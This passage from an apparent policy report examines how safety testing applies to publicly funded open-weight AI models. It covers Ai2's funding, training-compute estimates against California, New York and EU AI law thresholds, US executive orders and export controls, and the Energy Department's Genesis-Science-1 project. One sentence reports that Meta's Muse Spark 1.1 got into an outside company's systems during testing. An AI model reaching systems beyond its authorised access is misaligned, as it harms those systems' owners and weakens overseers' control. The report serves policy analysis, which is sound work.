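Ai2's main donor is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the fund would stop giving Ai2 a general annual budget and ask it to submit proposals instead. They expected the fund to favor practical uses of AI over open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its wider strategy.

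Hilf promised that work on Olmo would continue and said that all of Ai2's 2026 programs were fully funded. Clark said that the remaining team had the experience to carry out the NSF project. On November 30, Ai2 said that its commitment to open research was unchanged and announced a week of four releases, starting with Olmicro. The others were to include agents that do research and navigate the web.

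These statements are about continuing to publish models and do not commit Ai2 to testing them. A new chief executive could bring in outside biosecurity specialists or drop the WMDP questions, and the public terms of the NSF award would not prevent either. Ai2 has already abandoned the ImpACT plan and left safety scores out of its main results for Olmo Hybrid. Less money for foundation models could also mean fewer staff to run tests and more pressure to focus on the skills that attract users.

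Outside funders could have more influence as a result. If the Fund for Science and Technology switches to proposal-based funding, it could ask for a risk evaluation in each proposal. If it pays for less work on foundation models, Ai2 will depend more on NSF and Nvidia to build them, which would give NSF more leverage over safety than it had when it made the award.

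## How far AI safety laws reach publicly funded models

General AI laws apply to developers whether or not they take public money, so they could impose the duties that NSF's public terms leave out. California, New York and the European Union all have laws on models trained with the most computing power. These laws add almost no duties for the models Ai2 has published so far. The developer of a much larger publicly funded model would still not have to assess its dangers under the two state laws, but probably would under the European one.

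### Estimating training compute

All three laws base developers' obligations on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk".

The usual estimate for a language model is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

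Tokens are the words and word fragments the model reads. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Ai2 trained Olmicro 2.7B, the largest of the small models it released in November 2026, on 5.27 trillion tokens by Ai2's count:

6 × (2.7 × 10⁹) × (5.27 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is more than a thousand times below the American threshold.

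Olmo 3 32B used roughly a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, according to Ettinger and colleagues. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen 3, which suggests about 6 trillion for Olmo:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

For the December 2025 version, Ai2 ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and training uses 40% of that capacity, the extra run used at most about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 14% more. The total is still less than one-seventieth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

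A larger public project could get much closer to the legal thresholds. With the same assumptions, the 10,000 GPUs that the ATOM Project asked for would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Ninety days of training would use about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a 400-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens. The cluster would pass the EU threshold after 29 days and the American one after about 290, or in half the time with chips twice as fast.

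| Case | Training compute (FLOP) | California and New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro 2.7B | 8.5 × 10²² | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Not covered | Basic duties, reduced for open-source models |
| 10,000 GPUs for 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Full duties, including risk evaluation |
| 10,000 GPUs for just over 290 days | Just over 10²⁶ | Covered, with few duties for a developer with low revenue | Full duties, including risk evaluation |

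### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has no exemption for open-source, academic or nonprofit developers. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying", so posting weights online counts as deployment.

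The law covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations or have begun a training run that they intend to exceed that number. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. A university that lightly fine-tuned someone else's very large open model would probably not be covered, because the definition depends on the computing the developer itself has used or intends to use.

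Most of the important duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose annual gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer with lower revenue | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model by the time of its release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
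| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments by the time of release | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Ai2 would be in the middle column even if it trained a model past the threshold. If it received all $152 million from NSF and Nvidia in one year, and all of it counted as revenue, the total would be less than a third of the $500 million revenue cutoff. Nvidia's own revenue would count only if Nvidia and Ai2 were affiliates, which requires control.

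Ai2 would therefore have to publish details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It would not have to find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon. If it published nothing, it would break the law, but the act's civil penalty would not apply.

SB 53 gives the state no power to approve or block a model's release, even when the developer is large. A large developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and it must follow its own framework. A company that promised in its framework to withhold any model that gave expert-level help with biological weapons could owe a penalty for publishing one. Such a promise works as a release condition, but the company writes it and can change it if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

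SB 53 also applies an unusual marginal-risk test. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook as evidence that information was already available, but not another company's open model. NTIA's 2024 comparison did count model weights already in circulation, so a release could look harmless under that comparison but risky under SB 53.

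The incident rules fit open models less well. One kind of reportable incident is unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to injury or death, but nobody needs unauthorized access to weights that the developer lets everyone download. Harm from a catastrophic risk is still reportable, but the developer may never learn that its model was involved.

Federal funding could also override SB 53 in rare cases. The law does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. An award that required publication by a certain date would not create such a conflict, because the developer could post its report on the same day. A cooperative agreement that required secrecy about test results might create one, if it counts as a contract.

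California's legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the act's definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must consider the views of academics and the open-source community.

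### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law uses California's compute and revenue thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which would normally include a model that anyone in the state can download.

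New York, unlike California, exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state. Ai2's university partners on the NSF project could use this exemption, but Ai2 could not, because it is an independent nonprofit laboratory. Arcee AI, the Energy Department's partner on Genesis-Science-1, could not use it either, because it is a company. The exemption depends on the kind of institution, so it would protect a university that published a dangerous model but not a nonprofit that did similar research.

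New York allows 72 hours for reporting an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. New York's final law leaves out the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Auditors could have independently checked a developer's conclusions, but only for models above the threshold.

The federal government may try to overturn both state laws. Shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws. The order suggested several ways to challenge such laws, including a role for the Federal Trade Commission, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The outcome would make no difference to the models Ai2 has published so far.

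### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Olmicro 2.7B falls just below this compute threshold, and Olmo 3 32B exceeds it more than tenfold.

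Providers of general-purpose models normally have four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

The first two duties do not apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence if the developer also publishes its weights and information on its architecture and use. Olmo 3 appears to qualify. Ai2 would still need a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, though it already publishes the training data. None of the four duties requires testing for dangerous capabilities.

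A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk and loses the open-source exemption. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute used, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

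The EU AI Act has no revenue test like California's, so a nonprofit that used 10,000 GPUs for 90 days would have these duties too. The EU could therefore be the first to impose a firm legal duty to evaluate the risks of a model paid for by American taxpayers.

Ai2 might contest this in two ways. First, the Act does not cover models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion would fit a model used only in laboratories, but anyone can use an Apache-licensed model for any purpose. Second, the Act defines market supply as supply in the course of commercial activity, whether or not the user pays. A nonprofit could argue that giving away research models is not commercial, although this would be harder if it intended businesses to build on them.

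Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers and ask them to withdraw a model. A fine could influence the next release, but withdrawing an open model would have much less effect once people had downloaded it.

### Why compute is an imperfect measure of danger

Compute thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and others can check the figure if the developer publishes the model's size and token count. In SB 53, California tells its technology department to prefer definitions that allow such early and external checks. Tests for dangerous capabilities can assess a model's danger more directly, but only once there is a model to test.

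Developers differ in how much capability they get from the same amount of computing. Olmicro 2.7B scored 56.5 on Ai2's general benchmark suite, and SmolLM3 3B, another small open model, scored 56.7. SmolLM3 trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice Olmicro's total. The two models are about equally capable on these tests, but they fall on opposite sides of the Commission's 10²³ guideline.

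A model's design also affects its compute count. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters work on each token, and only those enter the formula. Training a conventional 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If only 20 billion of its parameters were active for each token, the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁴, well below the EU's systemic-risk line. The second model would probably be weaker, but by less than a factor of 20.

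A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, a method called distillation. New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The act would have applied only to developers that had also trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on such training, so it would not have covered a small laboratory distilling someone else's model.

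Training data may matter most for publicly funded science models. A small model trained on detailed virology data could be more useful to someone making a pathogen than a far larger one trained on novels and web pages. A high threshold saves small laboratories from expensive tests they mostly don't need, but a funder cannot assume every model below it is safe. The funder could choose tests to suit the project, such as biological tests for a model trained on virology papers.

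### The June 2026 executive order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, defines a "covered frontier model" by its cyber capabilities, with no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests.

Under the order, developers of covered models may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the models to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize a licensing requirement for publishing AI models. It also does not address biological or chemical risks, so a model that was excellent at virology but poor at hacking would not be covered.

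The order does not exclude open models, but officials reportedly excluded them in the detailed framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework defines covered models as closed-source, and that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot check its wording and have to rely on accounts from people briefed on it.

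That wording could matter, because every open model is private until its developer uploads the weights. Before then, officials could treat the model as closed or exempt it because the developer plans to release it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, discusses Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1 is closed, and during testing it got into an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that the newer model needs the same rigorous testing, whether or not Meta releases its weights.

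The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told industry representatives they were considering extending the rules to open models. Even if they did, Ai2's models would be covered only if they passed the classified cyber threshold.

The order does little to connect this review with federal funding. It does not name NSF or the Energy Department among the agencies that design the framework. Its only instruction on grant programs is to look for money that could fund applicants developing AI tools to detect software vulnerabilities. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and its statement about licensing restricts only what the order itself authorizes, so NSF could still make testing a condition of an award.

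Officials could also ask a developer to delay a release. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, two weeks after the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such pressure makes the framework voluntary in name only. A publicly funded laboratory would have even more reason to agree if it had not yet received most of its award. But an informal request might leave no public record, and the agency would not have to make one for the next model.

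### Export controls before and after publication

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

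Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items at risk of reaching foreign military intelligence services, but only if the items are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main rules on exporting technology with both civilian and military uses.

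Published model weights are generally not subject to US export controls. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the Export Administration Regulations do not cover unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Olmo 3 qualifies because its Apache licence lets anyone share it. Ai2's abandoned ImpACT plan would have barred people from passing on the original weights of a medium-risk model, and this more cautious licence might have left the model subject to export controls.

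Commerce could narrow this exclusion by changing the rule. The department already controls some published encryption software, as well as online files that computer-controlled machines can use to make guns. A similar exception for dangerous weights would face a constitutional challenge, since it is unclear whether weights count as protected speech, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. The exception would also come too late for models already published.

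A letter sent before publication could have more effect. Critics of the Anthropic order doubt that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, because the user never receives the model. Someone who downloads the weights does receive it, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that access to weights probably does release technology. If Commerce learned that an unpublished model was dangerous, it could try to require a licence before the developer uploaded it. The developer might reply that uploading is publication, which takes the model outside the rules, and the June letter did not settle whether that is correct.

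The Commerce Department has shown little interest in applying export controls to open models. The Biden administration's January 2025 control on advanced model weights excluded open models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, and the Trump administration abandoned that rule four months later. In August 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

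### Fundamental research and release conditions

A funded laboratory may have a second protection while its model is still private. The EAR do not cover technology or software that results from fundamental research and "is intended to be published", according to *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the rule as published by BIS, the Commerce bureau that administers it. An open science model seems a natural candidate for this exclusion, which lets a laboratory share unfinished weights with foreign colleagues without first asking whether it needs a licence.

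A release condition could put that protection at risk. Berkeley Lab, an Energy Department laboratory, tells its researchers that the exclusion applies only if they have accepted no restrictions on publication, such as a requirement for sponsor or government approval. If NSF amended Ai2's award so that Ai2 needed NSF's written permission to upload weights, the unfinished model might be subject to the EAR until NSF gave permission. In the meantime, Ai2 would have to check whether it needed a licence to give the weights to a foreign researcher on its team. The exclusion would apply again once the restriction ended.

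The effect might be small in practice, because no current entry on the export control list is aimed at model weights and many exports of unlisted technology need no licence. It could still cause legal costs and delays for a project with international staff. A funder could probably avoid the problem by requiring the developer to run specified tests and report the results before release, while letting the developer decide whether to publish. If the funder wanted a veto, it could restrict that veto to models that exceeded a stated level of danger in those tests, and plan for export advice as part of the award.

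## 2026: the Energy Department's Genesis-Science-1 and shared federal computing

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, three months after NSF announced its award to Ai2. The Energy Department leads the mission, whose goal is to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In July 2026 the department announced its first project to build an open-weight model, Genesis-Science-1 (GS1). Arcee AI, a San Francisco company, is building GS1 with scientists at the department's national laboratories.

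### What the founding order requires

The White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the Energy Secretary to run a shared system called the American Science and Security Platform. The platform combines supercomputers, cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI agents, tools for automated experiments, and large AI models for particular sciences. The Secretary had 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one national challenge. Biotechnology is among the fields the challenges must cover.

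Several of the order's rules could affect a model:

- The platform must meet federal requirements on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity.
- Outside collaborators who use the mission's datasets, models or computers must follow "uniform and stringent" rules on access, including export controls.
- The Secretary must set procedures for vetting users and collaborators to the highest standards.
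- The Secretary must write clear policies on who owns, licenses and sells what the mission produces.

The order has no rule on publishing a model's weights and does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Its security rules work well for a model that stays on government computers. But once a developer posts the weights, someone who would fail the department's vetting can download a model trained on the laboratories' data, even though vetting would still keep that person from the data itself.

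The policies that the Secretary has to write could include a release condition. For example, the order calls for standard "model-sharing agreements", which could require a test before publication. The Secretary must also report to the President every year on the platform's status, users, research results and partnerships. The report does not have to cover the models' risks, although the Secretary could mention them when asking for new powers.

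In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) pointed out that an executive order cannot create funding or legal authority. They also saw a gap in oversight, because federal rules clearly cover federally funded research but do not clearly cover a private scientist who combines a federal AI model with laboratory work that no agency pays for. They hoped the mission would spur the government to finish updating its dual-use rules. The new policy came on July 20, 2026, two days before the GS1 announcement, and left purely computational research almost untouched. Open weights widen the oversight gap, because the private scientist would not need the government's permission to use the model.

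### Where the Genesis money goes

The Genesis Mission had no defined budget at first, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). On July 22, 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. These include research awards, calls for proposals, datasets and research facilities from more than 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Kratsios told Congress the same day that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal science funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion is therefore a poor measure of new spending. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs the Genesis Mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to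 the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

The Energy Department also chose 278 research projects on July 22 from its own $293 million call for proposals. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) instead presented the $5 billion as funding for these projects. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (Department of Energy, 2026). The department could still cancel any of the selections while negotiating the awards.

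In October it added 12 larger awards, described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that technology companies have also pledged AI tools and computing credits. The table lists the main sums, some of which may overlap.

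| Amount | Provider | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | Congress, through September 2026 | Energy Department work on AI models for science |
| $293 million | Energy Department | The call that led to the 278 projects |
| $159 million | Energy Department | 12 larger projects announced in October 2026 |
| More than $5 billion | More than 15 federal agencies | Awards, calls for proposals, datasets and facilities |
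| $2.4 billion | Technology companies | AI tools and computing credits |

Two of the October projects will build AI tools for biology. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models for engineering crops and microbes. The University of Washington will develop tools for designing enzymes. Both projects have obvious benefits, but they involve the kind of specialized biological data that worried NTIA in 2024. The department does not say in its project descriptions whether the teams will publish their models.

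### Who builds GS1 and who pays

The Energy Department and Arcee announced GS1 on July 22 as well. It will be a "trillion-parameter-class" language model based on the next generation of Arcee's Trinity models, according to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). Arcee will combine it with software that lets the model carry out long scientific tasks, such as repairing old simulation code or working out why an experiment's logs are inconsistent.

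Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes the project's division of labor. Arcee obtains the computing power, prepares the training data, trains the model, and evaluates and releases it. Scientists at the national laboratories supply data and research software, choose realistic tasks, design evaluations, and check the model's results. Universities, companies, and nonprofits can offer data and tests through a website run by Argonne National Laboratory.

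Neither the department nor Arcee mentions any federal payment to Arcee in its announcements of the model. Arcee wrote in July that it "has secured the compute", but did not name the supplier or give the cost. It was also talking to companies that might provide more computing for training or evaluation.

Arcee could plausibly pay for GS1 itself with private investment. In September 2026 it raised funding at a valuation of more than $1 billion, according to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026). A source told Fortune that the round was worth at least $150 million. Arcee had built its entire 2025 range of models, including one with 400 billion parameters, for about $20 million.

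The two sides have therefore described only in-kind public support for GS1: scientific data, laboratory staff time, and the contribution website. A direct payment remains possible, since neither side published an agreement with its announcements. The founding order lists cooperative research and development agreements as one option for partnerships. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a company's project but cannot give the company money. That would fit the public description of GS1, but the department has not said which type of agreement it used.

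The form of support affects what the Energy Department could do if Arcee ignored its concerns. NSF can withhold the next instalment of Ai2's award, but the department has no payments to withhold if Arcee receives no federal money. It could stop supplying data, withdraw its scientists or refuse to let Arcee use the Genesis name. Those losses would hurt a company that markets itself to banks, hospitals and public institutions, but most of the threat would disappear once Arcee had the data and had trained the model.

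Contributors may have some leverage because they keep ownership of their material and propose the terms on which Arcee may use it. A laboratory could offer a valuable dataset on condition that Arcee test the finished model for misuse and share the results. The laboratory would have to set that condition before handing over the data, and the organizers would have to accept it when they reviewed the offer.

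### The checks announced for GS1

The department and Arcee have described more controls for GS1 than NSF and Ai2 have for OMAI. Most of these controls apply to the training data or to how laboratories use the model.

| Control | What people check | Effect on publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Release review by the department | Laboratory material before it enters the program | None announced |
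| Five-stage review of contributions | Scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and tests, technical fit, final selection | None announced |
| Human approval | Decisions on safety, security, publication and use of resources | Unclear |
| Evaluation by laboratory scientists | Whether the model's work is sound and reproducible | None announced |
| Early access for contributors | The model's performance during development | Outsiders could notice a danger before release |

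The release review is the firmest of these controls. The department must clear material from the laboratories before it can enter the program. This should keep out classified documents, but it does not cover what the model learns by combining thousands of cleared documents with the rest of its training data. Federal classification rules already account for a similar risk, that a collection of unclassified facts can reveal something secret. A review of the finished model could check for this, but nobody has announced one.

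Human approval sounds closer to a release condition. In *About Genesis-Science-1*, the Department of Energy promises that people will approve decisions on "safety, security, publication, and resource use". The promise appears in a description of the software that runs the model, just before a statement that GS1 will not have unrestricted access to the department's systems, so "publication" most likely means publishing the results of research done with GS1. Officials could also read it to include the weights, but the department has not explained who would decide or what would lead them to refuse.

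That software is the "governed" part of the project. It lets the model use only approved tools in isolated environments, and it records every prompt, tool call and change to the code. These records would be very useful to a laboratory checking how GS1 reached a conclusion. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without that software, and someone planning a cyberattack has no reason to add controls of their own. The department acknowledges that open weights do not remove the need for such controls, and leaves each institution to design and enforce its own, which a careful university can do.

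The evaluations mainly measure usefulness. Gil described GS1 as "answerable to the scientists" at the national laboratories, in a statement quoted in FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models*. Those scientists will judge whether the model can carry a project from plan to report, recover when a tool fails, and leave a record that others can follow. A model could pass all these tests and also be good at planning an attack. Contributors can submit their own evaluations, so a biosecurity group could propose a test for dangerous capabilities. The organizers would not have to accept it, and Arcee would not have to act on a bad result.

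The department also invites other developers to contribute open models. In its August 7 launch notice, the Department of Energy (2026) asked that these models have "transparent provenance with training data and evaluation procedures developed through this initiative". The wording is vague, but it could let the department set a common safety test for every model in the program. Argonne's version of the invitation (Department of Energy, 2026) includes only the request for transparent provenance. Both versions list "responsible AI" among the program's principles but attach no test or threshold to it.

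Reflection AI, which also develops open-weight models, could be another supplier. In May 2026 it agreed to provide AI models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

### The release planned for late 2026

Arcee planned to release GS1 openly before the end of 2026 but appears not to have done so by early December. The release is supposed to include the weights, a technical report, and examples of the environments in which Arcee trained and demonstrated the model. Neither partner has promised to publish the full training data or intermediate checkpoints. Without them, GS1 would be open-weight but not fully open, and outsiders could not trace a dangerous behavior to its source the way Goodfire did with Olmo 3.

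Selected contributors will get early access to GS1 for evaluation. This could serve some of the same purpose as a staged release, in which a small group uses the weights before everyone else, but Arcee has not announced one. If a contributor discovered that GS1 was unusually good at finding flaws in software, Arcee could delay publication and investigate, but it has not committed to doing so.

The timetable leaves little time for such an investigation. The first contributors of scientific text and code had to deliver their material by August 28, and those supplying tasks and evaluations had until September 14. Arcee then had 108 days to use the tasks and evaluations, finish the model, evaluate it and publish it by the end of the year. Further deadlines follow every three months, probably for later versions or other models. A careful outside test could easily delay the release into 2027, but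 the missed target would be almost the only harm to the department.

### Why GS1 is a harder case than Ai2's models

GS1 will have roughly 30 times as many parameters as the largest Olmo 3 model. The difference in training compute may be much smaller. Trinity Large, Arcee's 400-billion-parameter model, uses only 13 billion parameters for each token. It trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder, so the usual formula gives:

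6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about the same as Olmo 3 32B. Arcee has not published the equivalent figures for GS1. If GS1 has a trillion parameters, uses the same share of them for each token and trains on the same amount of text, it will need about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If it used all of them for every token, it would need about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the American threshold. GS1 could therefore be one of the largest open American models and still fall outside every legal duty to evaluate dangerous capabilities.

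Arcee can reasonably argue that the marginal risk will be low. Its chief executive, Mark McQuade, told Fortune that the company was trying to catch up with Chinese open models. If it only catches up, an attacker could download a Chinese model instead.

This argument is convincing for general skills such as ordinary programming, but weaker for the skills that set GS1 apart. Arcee wants laboratories to contribute partial runs, compiler errors and other messy material that polished benchmarks leave out, and Chinese developers may have no comparable data from American laboratories. The department is especially interested in tasks that standard AI evaluations cover poorly, so standard tests for misuse might not cover them either. A model that learned to repair old physics simulations could help a foreign weapons program as well as a fusion researcher, even if its training data contained no weapons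 code.

The first subjects planned for GS1 are scientific computing, experimental analysis, simulation, materials and energy. Biology is not on that list, so the immediate biological risk may be modest. But the department names biology among the fields its open models could serve, and it is looking for teams to adapt GS1 to particular sciences. Testing the original model would not show what a version later trained on virology data could do.

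The Energy Department is also much better placed than NSF to test a model. Its National Nuclear Security Administration oversees the laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons, and some of those laboratories also research biosecurity. Their specialists could compare a model's answers with classified information, which Ai2 could not do on its own. Weapons laboratories are taking part in the wider Genesis Mission, but the partners have not announced whether any of these laboratories will evaluate GS1.

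The department might keep any test of GS1 by weapons specialists secret, because even a list of the questions could be useful to another country. This makes the lack of an announcement harder to interpret. A hidden test is more plausible here than in NSF's award to Ai2. However, the department could announce that a test would take place, and who would act on the result, without revealing the questions. It has announced neither, although it has publicized the review of training material.

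The public evidence suggests that the department controls what its laboratories put into GS1 and lets Arcee decide whether to publish the weights. The unpublished agreement could change that conclusion if, for instance, it gives the department a veto over the release or requires Arcee to hand over a copy of the weights for testing first.

### Models trained on shared federal computers

Most researchers who use federal AI computing will apply for time on a shared machine and accept its rules, rather than sign an agreement like Arcee's. Teams on the 278 Genesis projects will get access to AI models, agent software and supercomputers through the mission's platform. Earlier federal awards paid for parts of the platform, including the American Science Cloud and a consortium to build scientific models, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*.

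The founding order requires the department to vet these users and protect the data they work with. It does not restrict what they do with a model they train there. A university team could pass the vetting, adapt an open model on a federal supercomputer and publish the new weights without violating the order. The terms for a particular machine or award could be stricter.

Scientists who use credits from a company would normally also have to follow that company's usage policy, which may forbid work on weapons or cyberattacks. In July Gil announced more than $800 million in contributions from the mission's industry partners, some of it possibly in kind, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Google's share was $40 million in cloud credits and use of its AI models.

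NSF shares computing through its own program, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Its plans for a permanent version include an operations center and regional hubs. NSF has also joined the Genesis Mission and committed to widening access to research infrastructure.

NAIRR draws on machines and credits from many providers, and each provider can set its own conditions. Finding out whether a user must test a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing it requires reading NAIRR's general terms, the provider's rules and the letter granting the computing time. NSF's general award terms and the announcement of a new hub are not enough to establish whether NAIRR users have this duty.

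A rule of this kind would need to cover small projects. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier for the ATOM Project's cluster, that is about 13 hours on a single GPU, or less than two hours on eight. A user could remove a model's refusals or add specialized biological knowledge with an allocation too small to attract much attention. A threshold based on computing time would miss such projects, so a provider would do better to ask every applicant what model they plan to change, what data they will use and whether they intend to publish the result. It could then require a test only for the few projects that involve dangerous subjects.

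## 2026: the dispute over safety conditions on American open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones, and said it would publish the weights. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Kimi K3's debut set off an industry campaign to defend open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Over the next three months, other groups proposed ways for the government to support American open models, and some wanted safety tests in return.

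### The July letter

Twenty-five companies and organizations signed the first version of the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", dated July 24. Nvidia put it together, according to Masnick (2026) on the technology blog Techdirt. The other signers included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Arcee AI, so a funder of Ai2's project and the developer of Genesis-Science-1 (GS1) both support the letter. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined within days. By August, the copy that Microsoft posted listed more than 250 signers, including Amazon, Goodfire and Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Ai2 and Anthropic are not on the list.

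The signatories ask policymakers to:

- give startups and researchers more access to computing
- invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, which they believe would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas
- treat distillation as a legitimate technique, and deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted laws and contracts

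The software developer Simon Willison found the defense of distillation the one surprising part of the letter.

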